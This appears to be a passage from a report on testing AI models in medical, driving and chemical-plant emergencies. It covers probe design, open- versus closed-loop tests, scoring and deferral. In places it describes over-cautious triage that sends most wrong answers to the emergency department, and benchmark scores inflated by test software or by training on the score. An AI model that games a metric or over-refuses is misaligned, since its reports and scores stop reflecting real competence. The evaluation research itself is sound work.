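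C ⇒ H by default, but K ∪ {B} ⊢ ¬H.

The second part means K and B together prove that H is false. A model fails if it follows the default anyway. Testers in other fields can use the same template. At the crossing, C is the lowered gate, H is the conclusion that staying put is safe, and B is the fact that the car is on the tracks.

Other questions use a familiar number in a setting where it means something different. In one, a patient has spent his whole life on a space station, where his normal blood pressure is about 90/60. He appears to be asleep, and his pressure is 75/59, which would be critically low on Earth. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, but the right answer was to try to wake him up.

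In the first results, from 2025, the best four models scored between 48% and 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. Shidara and colleagues tested newer models in a January 2026 follow-up. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, which was not significantly different from the physicians' 66%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast were also about level with the physicians.

Of the 20 questions that most physicians got wrong, Claude answered 11 correctly in at least 11 of its 15 attempts and was consistently wrong on five. A model that only copied what physicians usually do should have shared more of their mistakes. Experts can also get stuck on a familiar response, as the 747 pilots did when emergencies took an unfamiliar form.

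But the best models in the follow-up were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement, and the companies that made these four have not published full details of the training. The higher scores therefore show that models can now avoid many of these traps, but not that they learned to by imitating experts.

### What mARC leaves open

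With only 100 questions, mARC can't measure small differences between models. Shidara and colleagues give a range of 74% to 76% for Claude's score, but that range seems to reflect only how much the score varied between attempts at the same questions. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the score could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower.

Five physicians are also too few to set a firm expert standard. Three worked in internal medicine, one in pediatrics and one in neurology, but some questions were in other fields, such as neurosurgery, ophthalmology and obstetrics. The physicians had two hours for the test, or 72 seconds per question. A panel of specialists with more time might have done much better than 66%.

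The questions and answers have been public since February 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, checked for this on other medical exams by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four, which suggests they had seen some of the questions before. But their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorization probably wasn't the main reason for their high scores. The same check should work well on mARC, because a model that hasn't seen the question is unlikely to come up with Nobrain syndrome from a list of treatments.

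It is also unclear whether mARC measures flexibility at all. Three physicians judged whether each question was reasonable for a medical graduate, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that wrong answers come from the Einstellung effect. A model might choose the wrong treatment for the patient without a brain because it didn't know what the treatment was for, or because it thought the question was badly written, since a person with no brain can't be lethargic in the usual sense. The researchers accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases and say they wanted to find weaknesses in models' reasoning, not predict performance in a clinic.

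Adding a second version of each question, with one decisive fact changed, would help. If the lethargic patient had a normal brain and everything else stayed the same, a CT scan to look for bleeding would be the obvious choice. A model that ordered the scan for both patients would show the fixation that mARC is meant to detect. A model that asked for more history both times would have passed the original question only by being cautious. This is a real possibility because 53 of the 100 questions offer some way to ask for more information.

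To see how consistent the models were, Kim and colleagues changed each patient's age by up to ten days between attempts. This change was irrelevant, but a proper control pair would need a more noticeable one, such as giving the patient an invented condition that affects only hair color.

### When the right answer is missing

Removing a familiar answer from the options also makes it wrong. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions and confirmed that this was the right answer in 68 of them.

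All six models did worse on the changed questions. Bedi and colleagues don't report how many questions each model got right in both versions, but the range in the last column follows from the two scores.

| Model | Original version right | Changed version right | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 52 to 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 51 to 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 34 to 42 |
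| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 35 to 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 23 to 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 16 to 29 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. None of the developers has released its full training data.

Bedi and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that a model that really reasons about the patient should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. In the changed version, the model has to reject every treatment on the list, which is harder than recognizing a good one. It may also know the right treatment but pick the closest option, because "none" is seldom the answer in an exam. No doctors took the changed version, so we don't know how far their scores would have dropped.

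To make the result clearer, testers could add a control that keeps the correct option and replaces a wrong one with "None of the other answers". A model that had learned to choose this option whenever it appeared would fail the control.

The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* noted that the study left out the newest reasoning models. Later tests have found the same weakness in some newer models. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from difficult cases published by the JAMA journals and offered "None of the Above" instead. GPT-4o chose it about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 Chat about 50%. When the option said "I don't know", GPT-5.2 Chat chose it 25% of the time.

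These figures may make the models look worse than they are. Bedi and colleagues' clinician approved only 68 of 100 such changes, and Guo and colleagues don't describe a similar check, so some answers they counted as wrong may have been reasonable. GPT-5.2 Chat is also about a year old, and current models may do much better.

Choosing "none of the above" doesn't always show understanding. *RealFin* (2026), a test of financial questions, scored both the choice and the explanation. Several models correctly chose "none of the above" on more than 85% of the English questions but gave a valid reason on only 8% to 30%.

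MedPIC-Bench has this problem too, because "None of the above" can become the right answer when a warning no longer applies. Some of the models' apparent difficulty in withdrawing warnings may be a tendency to avoid that option. Testers could check for this by having models answer in their own words, although this can change scores in other ways ("Running the test and scoring the response").

### A car that follows its own brake light

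A driving model can also learn the wrong cue from ordinary trips. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. This is causal confusion, in which an imitator mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

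Such a model can score very well on recordings. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for a pedestrian in 30 of them in a row. The light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. A model that follows the light is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it agrees with the driver in 99.8% of frames. But when the model drives the car itself, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it never brakes for the pedestrian.

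Testers can expose this by controlling the pedestrian and the light separately.

| Scene | Good driver | Model that follows the light |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead, light on | Brakes | Brakes |
| Pedestrian ahead, light off | Brakes | Drives on |
| Clear road, light on | Drives on | Brakes |
| Clear road, light off | Drives on | Drives on |

Nearly every frame in the recording is like the first or last row, where the model is right. It gets two of the four scenes right but fails every pair that differs in one fact. When a pedestrian appears and the light stays the same, the model should respond differently but doesn't. Its response does change when only the light changes, although it shouldn't.

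Setting the light by hand is an intervention, which researchers write as do(light = on). For a good driver in a given road scene s,

P(brake | s, do(light = on)) = P(brake | s, do(light = off)).

Recordings alone can't easily show whether a model meets this condition, because in them the light almost always matches what the driver is doing.

De Haan and colleagues used the brake light as an illustration, but they also ran experiments. They trained identical networks by behavior cloning on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. One version of each network also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. These versions either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the network that received the number predicted the expert's recorded moves better but played worse.

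They also cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Its models learned by behavior cloning, with some added practice at recovering from disturbances. A model given its car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one without them, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions rather than 3.4. Collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

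In a real car, the misleading cue is more likely to be recent motion than a light on the dashboard. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a "latching" effect, in which a car that has begun to brake keeps braking because its past actions predict its next ones so well. Recent motion is harder to test with pairs. Testers can switch a light on without affecting anything else, but if they change a car's speed, they also change its stopping distance and perhaps the right response. They have to work out the right response for each speed and use as controls only the cases where it stays the same.

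Researchers disagree about what causes the problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* attributes it to covariate shift, a model's drift away from the situations in its demonstrations, and recommends measuring and correcting this shift. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. The two explanations suggest different fixes, but under either, a model that follows the light should fail the paired cases.

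One remedy is to show the model what the expert was looking at. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) reports that game-playing models trained on screens that displayed the previous action did far better when they also learned from records of where human players looked.

Systems that don't rely on imitation alone can have the same problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports causal confusion in three robot tasks where a model learned its goal from people's preferences between runs, even when it had many preferences to learn from. If the runs people prefer always share some irrelevant feature, the model may learn to aim for that feature. Testers can check for this with a control pair too, by changing the feature and seeing whether the model's rating of the run drops.

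## Running the test and scoring the response

Once testers have a probe and a reference standard, they have to decide what happens after the model responds and how to score the response. A poor choice on either can make the model look better or worse than it is.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Suppose a driving model always points the car half a degree too far to the left. At 15 m/s (about 34 mph), the car drifts sideways by about 13 centimeters a second. In an open-loop test on a recording, the model plans the next five seconds from where the human driver was, and its plan ends about 65 centimeters off. The next frame starts from the human's position again, so the error never exceeds 65 centimeters, even over an hour of driving. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the road from wherever the model has put the car. If the model keeps making the same error, the car is 2.6 meters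 off after 20 seconds and mostly in the next lane.

A better model would correct the drift, but an open-loop test can't show this either. Recovery, accumulating errors and interaction with other road users all matter in an emergency, and the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists them as things that open-loop tests cannot measure.

Open-loop tests are popular because they take little computing and give the same result every time. A closed-loop test can take hours of computing for each model, and its results vary between runs. It also needs a simulator that can render what the cameras would see from places where no camera has been. Xu and colleagues made WOD-E2E an open-loop test because simulating the sensors realistically would have taken too many resources. Some testers compromise by replaying recorded traffic around a car that can move freely, as in *DriveE2E*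 (2025).

| Type of test | What changes when the model acts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Nothing | Cheap and repeatable | Can't show drift or recovery |
| Closed-loop with replayed traffic | The car's position and what its cameras see | Other road users move as real people did | They can't react, so they may drive into the car |
| Closed-loop with simulated traffic | The car's position, its camera images and the other road users | Shows how the model deals with others' reactions | Simulated road users may behave unrealistically |

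*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for models that had taken both kinds of test. The closed-loop scores came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. In one comparison of seven models, UniAD stayed closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 0.73 meters, but had the second-lowest closed-loop score. Hydra-NeXt had the best closed-loop score and an average error of 0.92 meters.

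Open-loop scores based on collisions, road departures and progress along the route did much better. One such score ranked eight models in almost the same order as Bench2Drive did. But eight is a small sample, and SafeDrive dropped from third place to fifth. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, although the version of Bench2Drive they say they used excludes those penalties from its main score. They also mention work at Waymo in which open-loop and closed-loop results improved together among models of one design, but not across designs. A developer comparing two versions of the same model can therefore learn more from an open-loop test than a buyer comparing two companies' models can.

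Closed-loop tests can also mislead, because the test software may do some of the driving. Bench2Drive's standard controller is supposed to turn a model's planned path into steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that it often steers toward the next point on the route instead, and that in some scenarios it does so in more than half of all frames. When they prevented this on ten routes, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of VAD, another imitator, hardly changed. They also tested a dummy program that ignored its cameras and headed for the next route point at a constant 5 m/s. It scored 48.57 under the standard rules, within five points of both models.

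This flaw is especially bad for testing emergencies, because swerving around an obstacle takes a sharp turn, which the controller may replace with a gentler one toward the route. Bench2Drive's comfort score has a different flaw. It judges each second separately and always rates a stationary car as comfortable, so across eight models it mostly measured how long the car stood still (the correlation was 0.97).

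Running the probes without camera images, which can reveal a useless probe, can also reveal that the test software is doing the driving.

### The Rater Feedback Score

Scoring a driving response by its average distance from the recorded driver's path over the next few seconds can rank a crash above an escape in an emergency. Suppose a box falls off a truck and the recorded driver swerves three meters to the left. A model that swerves three meters to the right, onto an empty shoulder, ends up six meters from the driver's path, so it scores worse than a model that drives straight into the box and is only three meters away. The measure works reasonably well on an empty road, where there is usually one sensible path.

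Xu and colleagues designed the Rater Feedback Score for WOD-E2E to deal with this problem. It compares the model's path with three that a trained person has rated:

1. The rater picks the critical moment, when the car has to make a decision.
2. An existing driving model generates up to 64 paths that the car could take over the next five seconds. Software groups them by the kind of decision they involve and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 12.
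3. The rater chooses three of these, at least one of them good, and marks each out of 10. A path loses two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.
4. A program checks how close the tested model's path is to each rated path after three seconds and after five.

A path gets the full mark if it falls inside a box around the rated one. At 11 m/s or more, the box extends 1 meter to each side and 4 meters forward and back after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 meters after five. At very low speeds it is half as large. Write s for the rater's mark, d for the distance from the rated path and τ for the limit of the box, both measured sideways and lengthwise. Then

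score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m is the larger of d/τ sideways and d/τ lengthwise.

At each of the two times, the program takes the best score from the three rated paths. It then averages the two scores and raises the average to 4 if it is lower.

In the box example, suppose the raters gave swerving left 10 points and swerving right 9. A model that follows the path to the right gets 9. A model that swerves left but is 1.5 meters too wide after three seconds has m = 1.5 at that point and scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. If it is back inside the box after five seconds, it scores 10 there and 6.6 overall.

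The two ways of scoring agreed only loosely on 19 entries submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard. The paths from one entry, WayNet, were among the closest to the recorded paths, but its Rater Feedback Score was well below most of the other entries' scores.

The new score is better suited to emergencies than distance alone, but its penalty for disasters is too small. The lowest possible score is 4, so a model that scores 10 in nine cases and kills someone in the tenth averages 9.4, higher than a model that scores 9 every time. The written rules also deduct only two points for a single safety fault, so a path with no other fault would keep 8 points, more than the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path.

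The raters can also play the recording forward to see what the other road users did next, which exposes them to the hindsight bias that a panel should avoid. They can only rate paths that the existing model proposed. If none of the model's 64 paths at a railway crossing went through the gate, a car that broke through and escaped might get the same 4 points as one that did something absurd.

Developers have also begun to train on the score. Poutine's developers first trained it to predict paths from driving data, then used reinforcement learning with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward. Poutine scored 7.986, the highest of the entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, but less than half a point above the lowest. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks are saturated, which makes it hard to tell driving models apart and easy to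 miss dangerous failures.

For a probe, testers could first check whether the model's response was one the experts had accepted. They could then use a finer score to compare how well the models that passed carried out their responses.

### How imitators did as the driving got harder

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) measured how models that imitate human drivers perform in difficult traffic. The researchers, from Waymo, Google and the University of California, Berkeley, cut over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planning programs drove it. The researchers used these estimates to pick out the hardest segments.

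They compared four ways of training a driving model. One was behavior cloning, and another was a form of imitation that practices in closed loop. The third used only reinforcement learning, with penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The fourth combined these penalties with imitation. In the test, each model drove in closed loop through replayed traffic, and failed a segment if the car hit something or left the road. These are the results for models trained on the hardest tenth of the data:

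| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

Behavior cloning did worse when it was trained on all the segments, most of them uneventful. It then failed 4.35% of all segments and 9.74% of the hardest 1%.

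On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitator. Across all segments, the imitator did slightly better, but the difference was within the variation between training runs, so the average alone would have given no reason to add reinforcement learning.

The combined model may owe some of its advantage to driving less far, since a car that covers less road in ten seconds meets fewer hazards. But the replayed traffic probably counted against it, because real drivers might have braked when the car departed from the recording. Lu and colleagues examined 40 of the combined model's failures and 40 of the closed-loop imitator's. They found that another road user ran into the car because of such a departure in 15 of the combined model's failures and only six of the imitator's.

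The hardest segments also aren't necessarily probes. The results therefore show that imitators get worse as driving gets harder, but they don't show whether the imitators failed by doing the usual thing.

Reinforcement learning after imitation has since become common in driving research. Most of this training still uses recorded situations, according to *LaWanle* (2026), so models get little practice with the situations that their own mistakes create. Closed-loop results have nevertheless improved. In the figures that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD completed 16% of Bench2Drive's routes without an infraction, and the newer SparseDriveV2 completed 70%. The two models differ in design as well as training, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to reinforcement learning.

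### How the form of the question changes the answer

In written tests, the instructions can affect the result as much as the controller did in Bench2Drive. A widely reported example is a study of ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI service that gives health advice, including how urgently to see a doctor. OpenAI has not published full details of how it trained the service.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote 60 cases, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. Across the 960 responses, it did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes but under-triaged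 52% of emergencies, meaning it rated them as less urgent than they were. In one asthma case, its response identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

This looks like surface imitation, because the model responds correctly to familiar emergencies and wrongly when the danger is less obvious. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) question how much of this pattern was due to the test. The 52% error rate comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, all to versions of four cases. Two cases describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors, and the clinician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that those patients had to go to an emergency department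 at once.

The instructions also made the original test unlike an ordinary conversation. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department now. It could use only the information in the message and couldn't ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five other models 25 times in each of two forms, which differed only in how the model had to answer.

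| Model | Emergency care recommended, as a letter | Emergency care recommended, in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

A tester who saw only the letters would have concluded that three of these models didn't recognize the emergency. Across all 17 cases in this first study, patient-style messages with free-text answers raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%.

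The results of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' second study went against the idea that free text brings out what a model really knows. The study used the original 60 cases and six models, and kept the medical facts the same in every form. Two language models judged the free-text answers. None of the models' developers has published full details of their training.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
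|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models did slightly worse overall when answering in free text, and much worse on the emergencies. The scoring seems to be part of the reason. When asked about ketoacidosis without any test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges often counted this advice as C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

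So neither form is a neutral measure of competence. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that they collected a new response for each form, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and their second study left out the 16 variations.

A smaller check in their first study did include the variations, using the original wording of two emergencies. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of both cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 versions of the asthma case and 9 of the ketoacidosis case, and was especially unreliable when the story contained a misleading hint. As with paired probes, the form of the question was the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain why a model passed one version and failed another.

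Testers can give each probe in at least two forms and report the result for each. If a model fails in only one form, they should read its answers before deciding that it lacks the competence. It also helps to score what the patient would do and how soon, because "be seen today" and "see a doctor within two days" are different advice even if both fall under the same answer letter.

### When the final answer comes too late

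A model can also reach the right answer after poor judgment at earlier steps. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* in which Arya Rao and colleagues gave 21 general-purpose language models 29 published cases in stages. The models first received the patient's age, gender and symptoms, then the physical examination findings, and finally the laboratory results. Medical students scored each stage.

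When given all the information, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But early on, when asked to list the diseases that could explain the symptoms, every model failed to give an adequate list more than 80% of the time. Doctors use this list, called the differential diagnosis, to decide what to test for and what to rule out first.

In an emergency, a doctor may have to act on that list. Suppose a man comes in with sudden chest pain. A heart attack is the usual explanation, and doctors often treat it with drugs that reduce clotting. But a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, can feel much the same, and those drugs could make the bleeding fatal. A model that accounts only for a heart attack might recommend the drugs right away. If it identifies the tear after a later scan shows it, it gets full marks for the diagnosis, even though the patient could already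 be dead.

Rao and colleagues' test couldn't show such consequences, because each model received the next batch of information no matter how badly it had done so far. The models never had to order the right test to get its result. This is like an open-loop driving test. A closed-loop version would give the model only the results it asked for, and the patient's condition would change with the treatment.

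The 80% figure depends on how strictly the students marked the lists. A list that leaves out an unlikely, harmless disease may be incomplete without being dangerous. For a probe, testers should decide in advance which possibilities a competent doctor must consider before acting, and check for those at each stage. Rao and colleagues combined the stages into one score that penalizes uneven performance, and results ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Readers can't tell from this score which stage went wrong, so testers should also report each stage separately.

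### How to score stopping, asking and handing over

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A good doctor would often do the same. Stopping, asking for help and handing over to a person are all forms of deferral, and whether each is right depends on what happens while the model waits.

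On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, then wait for the reply. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number, and replies slowed. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars put on their hazard lights and stopped short of the intersection, while others stopped in the middle of it.

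Waymo (2026) told state regulators that 829 of its cars had been in the area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. By that measure the cars did fairly well, but the remaining stops could do a lot of harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way, and two fires where firefighters found Waymos in the road. City dispatchers called the company's emergency line 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

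The outage is weak evidence about imitation, because the full details of Waymo's training aren't public and the cars apparently had the right rule but sometimes waited for confirmation before using it. It does show why testing one car at a time isn't enough to judge deferral. In a test with one car and one remote worker, asking for confirmation would have taken a few seconds and looked sensibly cautious.

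Suppose 800 cars each need help after ten minutes of driving, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. Forty workers can answer 80 requests a minute and just about keep up. Twenty can answer only 40, so they take 20 minutes to get through all 800 cars. Each car then drives for ten minutes and waits for about ten, so half the fleet is standing still even though the cars are no less competent than before. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

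Whether a car should ask also depends on how long the answer will take. If the remote worker is always right, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c × w,

where p is the chance that the car would otherwise make a mistake, L is the harm from that mistake, w is the wait and c is the harm per minute of waiting. Suppose a mistake at a dark intersection would be as bad as blocking the road for 1,000 minutes, and the car has a 1% chance of making one. It should then be willing to wait up to ten minutes. With an ambulance behind it, a minute of waiting might be 50 times as bad, and the car should wait no more than 12 seconds. On railway tracks with a train coming, it shouldn't wait at all.

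Testers can therefore treat deferral like any other response, and ask the experts when it would be acceptable and for how long. The simulation should keep running while the model waits. Testers can repeat the probe with a quick reply, a slow reply and no reply, to see whether the model tries anything else. In a written case, they can prepare the patient's answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest, and score the advice after the model has had a chance to ask questions.

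The test also needs ordinary cases, because without them a model could pass by always choosing the most cautious response. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 112 written psychiatric cases to 15 chatbots whose developers have not released their full training data. The chatbots under-triaged only 5.5% of emergencies, but 763 of their 786 wrong answers were too urgent, and they were right in only about a fifth of the cases where the patient needed to see someone within a week. A program that sent every patient to the emergency department would have missed no emergencies, but it would also have sent many people who didn't need to be there.

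A robotaxi company's test should also cover the people who answer the cars' requests. Waymo says it now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and can tell its cars which areas have lost power. SFMTA has asked regulators to require companies to rehearse emergencies with city agencies, in tabletop exercises and on the road where necessary. Such a rehearsal would test the whole service in a closed loop, and could include a shortage of remote workers.

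Sometimes the right decision is to take the cars off the road before the emergency starts. In November 2026, Waymo announced that it would pause rides in the Bay Area ahead of storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). That may have been good judgment, but the company made the decision, so it doesn't show how the cars would have driven in the storm.

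## Testing responses to industrial upsets

A robotaxi company can take its cars off the road before a storm, but a chemical plant cannot avoid risk as easily. A shutdown stops production, and accidents tend to happen while plants are stopping or restarting. An upset is a departure from normal operation that needs a corrective response. Operators therefore first try to bring the plant back within its limits, and shut it down only if that fails.

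Automatic controls deal with ordinary disturbances, protective systems stop the plant when it becomes dangerous, and operators handle what lies between. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) notes that plants rely on operators especially when a fault falls outside the logic that engineers programmed in advance. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could do this work in a simulated plant.

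### The plant and its limits

The Tennessee Eastman process is a standard simulated plant, modeled on a real chemical process, that researchers have used since 1993 to compare control systems. Gases react to form liquid products. Other equipment cools the mixture, separates the liquid, returns unreacted gas to the reactor and purifies the product in a stripper column. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs, and it can't run steadily without automatic control.

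Basic controllers adjust the inputs every 36 seconds to keep temperatures, pressures and levels at their targets, or setpoints. The published control strategy adds two advanced parts. Composition trims correct the mix of reactants, and override loops cut production as the plant gets close to a limit. If the controls fail, interlocks shut the plant down as soon as it crosses one of these limits:

| Measurement | The plant shuts down |
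|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | At 3,000 kPa, about 30 times atmospheric pressure |
| Reactor temperature | At 175 °C |
| Liquid in the reactor | Below 2 or above 24 cubic meters |
| Liquid in the separator | Below 1 or above 12 cubic meters |
| Liquid in the stripper | Below 1 or above 8 cubic meters |

Alhazmi switched off the two advanced parts and put a language model above the basic controllers. The model can't move the valves itself. Each time the test software calls the model, it picks one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It can change one of nine setpoints, switch on one of the advanced parts, start a prepared procedure such as a 25% production cut, do nothing, or order a shutdown.

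Checking software rejects any action outside fixed limits. For setpoint changes and for switching on the advanced parts, it also simulates the next six hours and rejects the action if it leads to a shutdown. This simulation leaves out the true disturbance, which operators wouldn't know either. The model can test an action in a similar simulation before proposing it.

### Thirteen scenarios in three classes

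| Class | Scenarios | With basic controls only | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Five disturbances | The plant stays within its limits | Leave the plant alone |
| Safety gap | A wrong mix of reactants in four versions (alone, milder, with a second disturbance, and at high production), and the loss of a feed at maximum production | Reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa and the plant shuts down | Correct the problem in time |
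| Quality gap | Three changes to the required product grade, one of them during a disturbance | The plant stays within its limits but makes the wrong grade | Bring the product to the new grade |

Each scenario ran three times with different measurement noise, which gave 39 runs per controller. A run passed if the plant was still operating within its limits after 48 simulated hours. Any shutdown counted as a failure, even an orderly one that the model initiated.

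Alhazmi tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (at high and low reasoning effort), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without training them for the task or giving them worked examples. Their developers have not released their full training data. For comparison, Alhazmi ran the same scenarios with the basic controls alone and with a reference controller, the published strategy with both advanced parts turned on.

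### One upset from alarm to score

In the first safety-gap scenario, the reactants arrive in the wrong proportions and the pressure in the reactor climbs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort dealt with it like this:

| Simulated time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 h 54 min | The reactor-pressure alarm goes off. The model receives a summary of the alarm, the recent trends, the distance of each measurement from its limit, and the time left at the current rate. |
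| 2 h 54 min to 2 h 57 min | The model tries out the composition trims in the simulation. It diagnoses a wrong mix of reactants and proposes switching the trims on. The checking software compares this with doing nothing, and accepts it. |
| 2 h 57 min | The trims come on and begin to correct the mix. |
| Later calls | The model cuts production, then adjusts the level in the reactor. |
| About 6 h | With basic controls only, the plant would have shut down by now. |
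| 48 h | The plant is still within its limits, so the run passes. |

The test allows three simulated minutes for each decision, however long the model really takes. After a decision, the model waits at least 15 minutes for its next turn. It gets a turn when a new alarm goes off and at a check every two hours, up to 12 times per run.

These are the results for all 39 runs:

| Controller | Runs passed | Runs with a correct diagnosis at some point | Model cost per run |
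|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | 24 | Not applicable | None |
| Reference controller | 39 | Not applicable | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | $0.07 |

At low effort, Sonnet failed only once, when the mix of reactants went wrong during high production. It misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve, switched on the override loops and kept adjusting setpoints until the stripper overfilled at about 11 h 36 min. At high effort, with the same disturbance and noise, it correctly identified the problem, switched on the trims and cut production in stages to keep the levels under control. A single pair of runs doesn't show how much extra reasoning helps in general.

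GLM-5.2 failed once by changing a correct diagnosis to a feed loss that hadn't happened. It also failed in a scenario that needed no intervention, where it drained the stripper while responding to a disturbance that would have passed by itself. Across the four sets of model runs, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs where they should have left the plant alone, but only one of those 42 runs failed.

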